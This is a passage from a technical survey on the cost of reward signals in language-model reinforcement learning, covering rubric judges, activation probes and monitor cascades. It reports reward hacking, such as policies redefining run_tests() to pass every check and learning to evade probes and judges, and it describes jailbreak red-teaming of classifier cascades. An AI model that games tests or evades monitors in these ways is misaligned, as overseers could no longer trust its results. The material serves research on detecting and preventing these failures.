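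Bhattarai and colleagues report that judge calls dominated the time for each step, but they give no breakdown. Their set-up makes this plausible. They ran 32 judge workers, each handling four answers at a time, so 2,048 answers took 16 rounds. If a round took 10 seconds, scoring would take almost three minutes, which could easily be longer than an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write single-turn answers. More workers would shorten the wait but require more hardware. Weng and colleagues also measured a substantial delay, with a rubric judge adding 80 percent to the step time when it ran after generation.

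The results also show a risk in relying on one judge. The policy's average rubric score on new questions rose from 26 to 72 percent, but the judge that gave those scores, OpenAI's open-weights GPT-OSS-20B, had also supplied the reward during training. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could have learned to score well with this particular judge. Smaller gains on four outside tests, averaging 5 points, suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. Checking a sample of answers with a second judge would have added little compute, because the second judge wouldn't have had to run at every step.

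### Scoring all the criteria together

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) scored much longer answers with one call each. It trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to research a question on the web and write a report. Each training step had 32 questions and eight attempts per question. The step first used 32 calls to the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, one per question, to compare the attempts and write a rubric for them. It then used 256 more calls, one per attempt, to score all the criteria together.

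Li and colleagues estimate that their judge, which scores all criteria together, cost 60 to 70 percent less than the one in DR Tulu, an earlier system for training research agents that scored each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls are expensive because the judge has to read the whole record of the agent's work each time. But the estimate also reflects a switch to Gemini 3 Flash. DR Tulu wrote rubrics with GPT-4.1, which cost four times as much per input token as Gemini 3 Flash, and scored answers with GPT-4.1-mini, which cost slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much joint scoring would save with the same judge model.

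At the published price of $0.50 per million input tokens, reading an attempt of the maximum length, 26,624 tokens including the prompt, costs about 1.3 cents. Reading 256 attempts of that length costs about $3.40 per step, or $4,800 over the 1,400 steps of training, without counting the rubrics or the judge's own output. The run reserved 10,368 GPU-hours, which would cost about $21,000 at $2 an hour, so the judge could cost about a quarter as much as the GPUs. If it reread every attempt for each of ten criteria instead of scoring all ten together, it could cost about $48,000, more than twice as much as the GPUs.

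Li and colleagues started with 32 GPUs but used only 16 for the last 13 of the 20 days because their API services couldn't keep up. The agent also used these services to search the web, so the judge may not have been the main cause.

Joint scoring has a possible cost in accuracy. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if a judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, and the criteria have equal weights, the variance of the total reward is

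$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\frac{\tau^2}{K}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the error on a single criterion. With ten criteria, the typical error in the reward is about a third of the typical error on one criterion, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. But a judge that scores all ten in one call may form an overall impression and let it affect every score. If the errors all go the same way, averaging removes none of them. Separate calls probably make the errors less alike, though they can't remove a bias that the judge applies every time.

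### Reading the shared text once

A developer can score each criterion in a separate call and still get some of the savings from joint scoring by storing the results of processing the text that the calls share. This technique, called *prefix caching*, works only for text at the beginning of the judge's prompt. Separate calls for each criterion share the answer, so the answer should come first. If the judge scores all the criteria together, the rubric should come before the answer, because all the rollouts for a training prompt share the rubric.

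For each answer, Bhattarai and colleagues' judge also read the passage behind the question, which could be up to 50,000 characters, or roughly 12,500 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B uses about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. The table shows the judge's overhead on an 8*N* step for the 8-billion-parameter policy, assuming that the answer and the rubric were 1,000 tokens each and the judge wrote 500. It ignores the extra compute for long contexts.

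| What the judge reuses across 32 answers | Tokens processed per answer | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15,000 | 169% |
| The passage | about 2,900 | 33% |
| The passage and the rubric | about 1,900 | 22% |

The published prompt gives the passage, the question, the answer and then the criteria, so the software can reuse the passage but not the criteria. Moving the criteria before the answer would give the result in the last row of the table, but it could also change the judge's scores, so a developer would need to test the new order.

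Caching doesn't reduce the text that the judge writes, so it would save very little for a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and then reasons for 5,000. The stored results also take up GPU memory, and the software may delete them before the next call if too many prompts are in progress. Grouping the calls for each prompt makes this less likely.

### Writing the rubric once

Writing a good rubric takes more skill than applying one, so Bhattarai and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, write roughly 100,000 questions with rubrics before training and used the smaller GPT-OSS-20B to score the answers. Each prompt had 32 answers, so each rubric from the larger model was used in at least 32 judge calls.

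However, a fixed rubric can become useless as the policy improves. If all the answers to a prompt satisfy a criterion, or none do, the criterion no longer changes the advantages, but the developer still pays for the judge to check it on every answer.

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) revised such criteria during training. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers without seeing the rubric and four while seeing it. A judge then decided whether each answer met each criterion. A language model made a criterion stricter if all eight answers met it, and easier if none did, so that partial progress earned some credit.

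The judge then rescored the answers only on the criteria that had changed and reused its other verdicts. Scoring eight answers on ten criteria takes 80 verdicts, and if three criteria change, the judge gives 24 more instead of another 80. On a set of health questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 42.2 percent after 250 steps, slightly above the 41.9 percent that a fixed-rubric method reached after 500.

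The method also has to rewrite criteria, judge the changes and train on extra signals, so halving the number of steps doesn't halve the compute. Zhang and colleagues report that it still reached this score in less time. They also had three other judges grade answers to medical questions, and their method beat the fixed rubric by 3 to 4 points on average with each judge. The improvement therefore didn't depend entirely on the preferences of the judge used in training.

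Li and colleagues wrote new criteria at every step by comparing the attempts the agent had just made. This took 32 of the 288 calls in a step, or 11 percent, and let the judge look for failures nobody had anticipated before training. When one call covers a whole group of attempts, updating the rubric takes little compute compared with scoring each attempt.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

One score for a whole answer doesn't show which part was good. A developer can score each sentence or step instead, but this takes much more compute if the scorer has to start again each time. In S2T-RLHF, a training method with finer-grained rewards, repeated queries to the reward model increased the time per training step by 81 percent, from 11.67 to 21.18 seconds.

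If a reward model scores an answer after each of ten equally long sentences and rereads it from the beginning each time, it processes 5.5 times as many tokens as it would in one pass. A reward model that reads from left to right can avoid this because it has already processed the first sentence when it reaches the second. If developers train it to output a score at the end of each sentence, it can produce all ten scores in one pass.

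An AI judge can also return several scores in one reply. Li and colleagues had a judge score their agent's planning, research, review and answer in a single call. Each stage earned its own score plus a share of the later ones, so a plan was rewarded for the useful work it led to. Planning, for example, earned its full score plus 0.4 times the score for research, 0.6 times the score for review and 0.8 times the score for the answer.

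In comparisons of 600 steps each, stage scores gave better average results than scoring the answer alone. Li and colleagues also prove that stage scores give a more accurate update as long as the information they add outweighs the judge's errors. The judge already reads the whole record, so the only added tokens are those for the extra scores and the criteria for the earlier stages.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models

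DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, explained its choice of rewards in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model. The company first trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, using only rules to score it. One rule checked whether the answer was correct, for example by running code against tests, and another checked that the reasoning appeared between the required tags.

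DeepSeek gave two main reasons for not using a neural reward model: the policy might learn to exploit it during large-scale training, and retraining it "needs additional training resources" and complicates the process. The second reason concerns the compute for retraining, not for scoring answers. By the FLOP rule, a reward model as large as the policy adds 25 percent to an 8*N* step if it only reads each answer, and about 100 percent if it also trains on each one. A developer could retrain it on a sample of the answers, but would also need new labels.

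The two reasons are connected, because a reward model needs retraining as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate as training went on if they left it unchanged, but stayed accurate if they updated it at every step. When they scored critiques during generation, updating and running the reward model took about a fifth of each step's time for the smaller policy and a quarter for the larger.

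DeepSeek still used reward models in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 itself, to score answers to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness, which rules couldn't do. In a revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek added that it used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The company evidently had enough compute to run the reward models, so the risk of reward hacking seems to have limited their use in this stage more than compute did.

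DeepSeek has since adopted a scorer that uses more compute. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, it kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks but scored general tasks with a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, and a separate rubric for each prompt. Other developers now use DeepSeek's models as judges. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to check every criterion on every answer during training.

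## Can a probe on a model's internals replace an expensive judge?

Instead of paying a large model to judge every rollout, a developer can pay it to judge a sample and train a probe to predict its verdicts. The labels are a fixed cost, and each later use of the probe takes very little compute. The method has five steps:

1. The starting policy writes a set of rollouts.
2. The expensive judge labels each one, for example as correct or incorrect.
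3. A language model processes the same rollouts, and the software saves its activations from one or two layers.
4. The developer fits a probe that predicts the judge's labels from the activations, and tests it on rollouts held back for the purpose.
5. During reinforcement learning, the probe's output takes the place of the judge's score.

The simplest probe computes

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

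where *h* is the list of activations at the last token, *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The output estimates the probability that the judge would approve. The language model has already done the work of processing the text, so the probe has only a few thousand weights to learn and can manage with fewer labels than a full reward model.

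A probe can replace a judge only if the activations contain the information the judge uses. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found that less than 1 percent of the values in a layer were enough to predict moderately well, before a model began its answer, whether it would solve a problem.

Activations can also contain information that a model's written verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weights judges on a benchmark built so that the better-looking of two answers is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 46 percent of the time, which is below chance, while probes on the same judges' activations reached 85 percent. But always choosing the shorter answer scores 80 percent on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the effect of length and other surface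 features, the probes reached 69 percent. If a probe used in training relied on length, a policy could satisfy it by writing shorter answers.

The compute a probe needs depends on whose activations it uses. Using the policy's own activations adds almost no compute, but training can change them. A frozen copy of the starting policy avoids that problem, but it has to process every rollout, which adds 25 percent to an 8*N* step. Some GRPO steps already run a frozen reference model over the finished text, and the probe could use that model's activations with almost no extra compute. A developer can also put the probe on a separate, smaller model.

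### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weights Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their expensive judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

They trained four probes. One marks each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, the policy gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes grade the policy's reply, one for retractions and one for corrections, and their scores provide the reward.

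To get labels, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers. Gemini extracted roughly 5 million claims from them, checked each one twice against the web, and found no support for 23 percent. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 659,000 of these attempts. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

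In each training step, the policy wrote 32 replies for each of 1,024 flagged claims. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed all 32,768 replies, and the probes scored them from its activations. The frozen copy also wrote short verdicts on whether each reply was readable and specific, and replies that failed these checks received no reward or a small penalty. So the probes replaced the judge only for the part of the reward that needed web search.

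The policy first learned to retract more claims, which was the easiest way to earn reward. By step 60 it correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13 percent, but fixed fewer than 3 percent. Prasad and colleagues had expected this and had designed the reward for retractions to fall automatically when they became too common. By step 360 the policy fixed about 16 percent and correctly retracted 36 percent.

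### What the $3,818 leaves out

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, or 90 times the $3,818 for their own probe pipeline. The first figure is 32,768 replies per step, times 300 steps, times $35 per thousand web searches. The second is the 12.43 hours the run spent computing rewards, times 128 GPUs, times $2.40 per GPU-hour.

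The calculation doesn't include the labels used to train the probes. At the same search price, and assuming one charge per request, they would have cost about $58,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gemini as the reward for 300 steps | $344,064 |
| Probe pipeline for 300 steps | $3,818 |
| Grading 659,000 replies to train the reward probes | about $23,000 |
| Checking 5 million claims twice, ten per request | about $35,000 |

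The probes were about 13 times cheaper for this run with the grading labels included, and about 6 times cheaper with the claim checks included as well. The cost of the claim checks isn't entirely due to the reward, because a run with Gemini as the judge would also have needed some way to find false claims.

By the break-even formula, the probes took about 20 training steps to save as much compute as the grading labels had used, and about 51 to save as much as the full set of labels had used. A second run with the same probes would reduce compute by nearly the full factor of 90.

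The Gemini figure is a low estimate because it leaves out the price of tokens and the extra replies that the training software discards. But training with a more accurate reward might have taken fewer steps. Nobody trained a policy with Gemini as the reward, so the experiment shows how much cheaper the probes were but not how much quality was lost by using them.

Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with a judge that costs about as little: Gemma itself, grading replies in words. When each method picked the best of 256 replies, those picked by the probes dealt with 34 percent of the caught hallucinations, and those picked by the written grades dealt with 22 percent. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the policy hallucinate more.

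### Where the 58 percent comes from

The finished system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction depends on the probes still running after training. The probes flag a claim as the policy writes, and the software inserts the policy's correction before the answer continues. This table, calculated from the published results, shows the number of unsupported claims per answer.

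| System | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy with corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims it put right | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from a change in how the policy answers by itself. The 35 points come from the policy making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once corrections have been inserted. The last 13 points come from the claims that the corrections fixed or withdrew, minus the damage the corrections did.

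Some of this reduction would have happened without any training. The original model had 31 percent fewer hallucinations with the same detection probes and inserted corrections. The trained policy had about 57 percent fewer when it wrote one reply per flagged claim instead of choosing the best of 32, so the probe reward accounted for about 25 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled replies reached 39 percent in a single run, which suggests that the labels were more useful for the reward than for imitation.

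As a side effect, training made the model less likely to keep true claims that the detection probe had flagged by mistake. The original model kept 38 percent of them, but the trained policy kept almost none. Keeping a claim earned no reward, so the policy learned to change everything it was asked about. It changed a true claim this way about once per answer, and the totals above include these changes as damage.

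Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a systematic mistake by Gemini would not show up in these results. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such mistakes.

### A small judge that doesn't write its verdict

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced a rubric judge's written verdicts with a probe. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer science questions, with about 7.5 grading criteria per question. In one run, an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. In another, a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model processed the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and a linear probe on its last activation estimated the probability that the answer met the criterion.

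| Reward | Total judge time | Length of run | Final rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter model with probe | 2.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter model with written verdicts | 25.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 0.594 |

The written verdicts took 10.7 times as much judge time, but the run was only 1.26 times as long. Judge time is summed over calls, many of which ran at once, so 25 hours of judging fitted into an 11-hour run. Writing rollouts, updating the policy and saving checkpoints took the same time with either judge. Saving almost 23 hours of judge time therefore shortened the run by only 2 hours and 20 minutes.

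The table leaves out the cost of labelling the probe's training data. Before training, GPT-4o labelled 500 answers, or 3,766 individual criteria, for about $2.43. In a separate test, a probe trained on 100 questions was nearly as accurate as one trained on 1,000.

Much of the saving comes from using a smaller model, since the judge that wrote out its verdicts had 4.7 times as many parameters. But the small model would have been a poor judge without the probe. Xie and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The small model scored 0.44 with written verdicts and 0.84 with the probe, while the larger model scored 0.61 with written verdicts.

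The overhead formula shows that having the small model read each answer 7.5 times adds about 80 percent to the compute for an 8*N* step, compared with 375 percent for the larger judge. The probe's prompt puts the answer before the criterion, so prefix caching could reduce the 80 percent to about 11 percent plus the compute needed to process the criteria.

The higher final score is weaker evidence for the probe than the saving in time. Each reward had a single training run, the evaluation used 100 questions, and the error margins of the two scores overlap. GPT-4o also did the final scoring, which gave the probe an advantage because it had been trained to imitate GPT-4o's labels and the written-verdict judge hadn't. In a blind comparison, a human preferred the probe-trained policy's answer on 72 of 100 questions, but the alternative was the untrained model, not the policy trained on written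 verdicts.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage for probes on two tasks in which a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues used a very small model whose written verdicts were especially poor. A developer whose judge already gives good verdicts would gain less accuracy from a probe but would still save the time the judge spends writing.

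### Penalties and filters against reward hacking

A probe can also be used to look for bad behaviour. Several experiments have tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open-weights model from Alibaba, using programming exercises that contain a loophole. The environment checks the model's code by calling a function named run_tests(), but the model can make any answer pass by defining its own version of that function. Before training, the model did this in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 200 training steps with no safeguard, it did so in 79 percent.

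An early benchmark compared three monitors on this loophole: ground truth, which always identifies a hack correctly; a linear probe; and an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested each monitor in two ways, using it either to penalize flagged answers or to exclude them from the update. Each combination had only three training runs.

| Monitor | As a penalty | As a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
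| Linear probe | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| AI judge | Some protection, but less learning | Two of three runs learned to hack |

To save money and time, the researchers used a small model as the judge, turned its reasoning off and asked for one verdict per answer, which limited the judge's quality. It identified hacks with 67 percent accuracy on held-out answers before training, but only about 50 percent during training. It still caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacks, so most of its mistakes were false alarms, which penalized honest code and made the policy learn less.

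The probe penalty prevented hacking even though the probe was only 80 percent accurate during training. Ground-truth labels with 10 percent flipped at random did worse, with an average of 15 percent of answers showing hacking, but a single bad run accounts for that result. With three runs per method, one run can reverse the ranking.

Penalties generally worked better than filters. A filter stops the policy from learning from a flagged hack but doesn't discourage it, and related behaviors can keep growing. If the filter removes most of a batch, the few hacks that get through also have more influence on the update.

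The monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of runs in which the policy learned to hack, and changed little in the others. There were too few runs to tell whether the policy had learned to avoid detection or its answers had become less like those the monitors could classify.

The probe also used more hardware than its computation required. An ordinary run took about three hours on four GPUs, while a run with the probe took about three and a half hours on five, which is 46 percent more GPU time. The extra GPU computed activations in a separate pass. Collecting them while the policy was generating would have avoided much of the added GPU time.

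### The result with ten runs

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested the same loophole with ten 400-step runs per method. It used a much larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, though most experiments still ran the judge without reasoning. This time, the model learned to hack in most runs with a simple probe penalty or judge penalty.

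The probes' different training data probably explains much of the conflict. The early benchmark used a probe trained on examples of this loophole and two similar ones. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other datasets, as a developer would have to do before knowing what the policy will exploit. When they trained a probe on outputs from three runs that had learned this hack, it also suppressed hacking.

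A probe of the second kind requires the developer to let some runs go wrong and then label the hacks. That costs perhaps $60 a run in an environment this small, but a large model could require repeating an expensive run. A developer who can label the hacks accurately enough to train a probe may also be able to close the loophole, which would be safer than relying on the probe.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. These simulated monitors did as well as or better than real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, so the policy can learn to write more answers of that kind, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn.

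Even random errors can make hacking worthwhile if there are enough of them. In this environment, a hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25, since the policy solved roughly 35 percent of the problems, and a hack earned less. If the monitor catches only 70 percent of hacks, a hack earns 1.4 on average, more than an honest attempt. A larger penalty would make hacking the worse option again, but it would also punish honest answers more severely when the monitor flags them by mistake. Wong and colleagues found that frequent or large penalties suppress hacking better but are more likely to teach the policy to evade the monitor.

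### What freezing the model prevents

A policy can evade a probe in two ways, which Wong and colleagues call *semantic evasion* and *representation evasion*. In semantic evasion, the policy writes the kind of text that the probe already misclassified before training. In representation evasion, the policy's weights change so that the same text produces different activations, and the probe no longer classifies it correctly. To distinguish the two, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the same text twice, once with the trained policy's activations and once with the original model's, and compared the scores.

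Representation evasion is possible only if the probe uses the activations of the model being trained. For this reason, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate practice problems, runs its probe on a frozen copy of the model. The probe's reward then depends only on the text, so the model being trained can't raise it by changing its own activations.

Freezing doesn't prevent semantic evasion. The policies in Wong and colleagues' experiments learned to hack through semantic evasion first, and their activations shifted only after hacking had become common. A frozen copy would therefore probably not have stopped these runs from hacking, but it could have prevented the later shift in activations. Such a shift might make other interpretability tools unreliable, which is one reason some researchers would keep probes out of training altogether.

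Representation evasion also appeared where hacking didn't, so a developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have missed it. The probe trained on three hacked runs suppressed hacking in new runs that saw the training problems in a different order, but its scores on the policy's activations fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores did not fall like this when the runs repeated the original order.

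AI judges have a similar weakness. With the judge's penalty, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the judge was slightly worse at catching these hacks.

The frozen probes in the rubric experiment also show signs of semantic evasion. This table compares the average reward near the end of training with GPT-4o's score for the same policy.

| Reward | Average reward in training | GPT-4o's score |
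|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter model with probe | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 8-billion-parameter model with probe | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 8-billion-parameter model with written verdicts | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The averages come from only 32 training answers per run, and GPT-4o scored answers to different questions, so small gaps mean little. But both probes gave much higher scores than GPT-4o did, by a wider margin than the written verdicts. Before training, the larger probe agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than the smaller one did, yet it produced the worst policy Xie and colleagues trained. By the end of training, this probe gave nearly every answer full marks. With GRPO's usual rescaling, tiny differences between these scores, perhaps mostly noise, could have determined the updates.

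Prasad and colleagues had better results with their frozen probes. Gemini's grades kept improving during training, which suggests that writing good corrections was easier for the policy than finding text that fooled the probes. The probes also worked equally well on the trained policy's activations, so the finished system doesn't need a second copy of the model. They accept that longer training could change this.

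### Missing knowledge and outdated labels

A probe can't recover information that the model doesn't have. Gemini could look up a date on the web, while the probe had to predict the result of that search from what Gemma had learned in training. If training left Gemma confident in a false date, its activations may look the same as they would for a true one. This may partly explain why the detection probes caught only 56 percent of the hallucinations in the finished system.

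The same limit appears on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Probes on the 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested agreed with the reference labels 55 percent of the time, and so did the judges' verdicts when averaged over both orders of the answers. Neither was much better than guessing, so the judges' internals probably contained little useful information for a probe to find. A larger model might contain more, but running it over every rollout would use up some of the compute that the probe saves.

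Probes also become less accurate on text that differs from their training examples. The small rubric probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Xie and colleagues doubled the test set by adding answers from two unfamiliar models. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.72 on medical ones, while a probe trained on medicine scored 0.78. A policy changes during training, so its later answers may differ just as much from the labelled answers used to train the probe.

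New labels can correct for this, but their price varies widely. Another set for the rubric probe would cost a few dollars, so a developer could replace the labels many times during a run. Another full set of graded replies for the hallucination probes would cost about $23,000. Checking whether those probes still agreed with Gemini on 1 percent of the replies during training would have cost about $3,400, nearly as much as all the probe rewards together.

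## How does screening with a cheap check cut the cost of an expensive one?

A developer doesn't have to choose between a probe and an expensive judge. In a *cascade*, a cheap check runs on everything and sends only what it flags to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per item, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap check flags a fraction *f*, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

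Suppose a probe adds 0.1 percent to the compute of running a model and flags 5 percent of the traffic, which then goes to a classifier that takes as much compute to run as the model. Together they add 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 percent, compared with 100 percent for running the classifier on everything. These percentages are relative to the compute a deployed model uses to process text. A training step also updates the weights, which takes more compute, so the same probe and classifier would add only about 1.3 percent to an 8*N* step.

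The total compute per item can't fall below $c_1$, the compute the cheap check uses, because that check runs on every item. If the cheap check uses a third as much compute as the expensive one, screening can cut the total by at most a factor of three, however few items it flags, and saves nothing once it flags two thirds of them. False alarms matter less than usual because each one only adds a call to the expensive check, but misses matter more because the expensive check never runs on those items.

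### Reusing the model's own computation

Most of the evidence on cascades comes from monitoring deployed models for misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. Screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet.

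In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid most of that computation by reusing activations that the protected model already computes. One method used a linear probe, and another retrained a copy of the model's last layer to detect harmful prompts. They trained each detector on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons, and tested it on about 6,500 other harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. They compared detectors at false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 percent.

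| Detector | Assumed overhead | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 25% | Used here for comparison |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than the separate classifier |
| Probe scoring every token | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The overhead figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The probe figure is probably far too high, because a linear probe needs very few operations.

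One probe averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes a dangerous request that takes up only a few words of a long prompt. The better probe scores each token, smooths the scores with a running average and keeps the highest value.

Cunningham and colleagues also used these detectors to screen prompts for a classifier as large as the protected model. This cascade cut compute by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing detection. Some cascades even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the detector cleared harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged by mistake. But the test jailbreaks came from people attacking other systems. Someone attacking the cascade directly could look for prompts that get past the detector, which would then never reach the large classifier.

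### Checking the formula against a production system

Anthropic later had people attack cascades directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems designed to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers, people paid to find weaknesses, looked for a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

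| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

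The first cascade screened traffic with a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the larger one, and passed about 10 percent of traffic on to the larger one. By the formula, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything, a 2.3-fold reduction. The published reduction relative to the old single classifier is 5.4-fold, but much of that comes from newer models and better software, since the new larger classifier alone already used a third of the old one's compute.

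The small classifier accounted for 77 percent of the first cascade's compute, so replacing it with a probe removed most of the total. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which lowers the formula's result from 0.43 to 0.055, a further reduction of 7.9 times. The published figure is about eight. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier.

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1 percent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7 percent for the first generation. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system ran in shadow mode, where its verdicts don't affect users. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on. Sonnet 4.5 is a cheaper model, so the same classifier would probably be a larger share of the cost there.

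Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single successful attempt. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two successes. The result is good evidence that the large saving didn't noticeably weaken the system, but weak evidence that it made the system stronger. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

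On a fixed set of jailbreaks, averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores also caught attacks that either would have missed alone, because their mistakes were less similar than those of two classifiers.

### Sending on the uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe passes on anything that looks suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule, which Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. The software accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and otherwise sends the query to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. A version that sent about 8 percent of queries to Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide.

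Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8 percent of queries to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, if those queries were of average length, so the cascade probably sent fewer or shorter ones. Some test prompts were around 900,000 tokens long. When lengths vary this much, *f* should be the share of tokens flagged, not prompts.

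Long prompts also caused probes to miss attacks, and a probe on the average activation missed 99 percent of them. Training another type of probe on long examples solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe that takes its highest score over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3 percent, despite training only on short examples. It still missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21 percent. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

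Savings are smaller when more cases are uncertain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect conversations in which a model's mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model used about a million times less compute than a language model monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55 percent. Cascades typically matched a language model monitor with a third to a half of its compute. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter monitor had to process 40 percent of the conversations, which by the formula reduces compute by a factor of 2.5. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a much larger share than would be expected for jailbreaks in ordinary traffic.

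### What changes during training

A monitor on a deployed model can let an unflagged answer through, but a training step needs a reward for every rollout. This is easy if the cascade supplies a penalty for misbehaviour, since unflagged rollouts get a penalty of zero. A cascade that grades quality has to combine scores from two models, which may use different scales. Suppose the reward model would give two equally good answers to a prompt 0.6 each, and the judge would give them 0.8 each. If only one of them goes to the judge, GRPO gives it a higher advantage, and the policy learns to write answers that are hard for the reward model to score.

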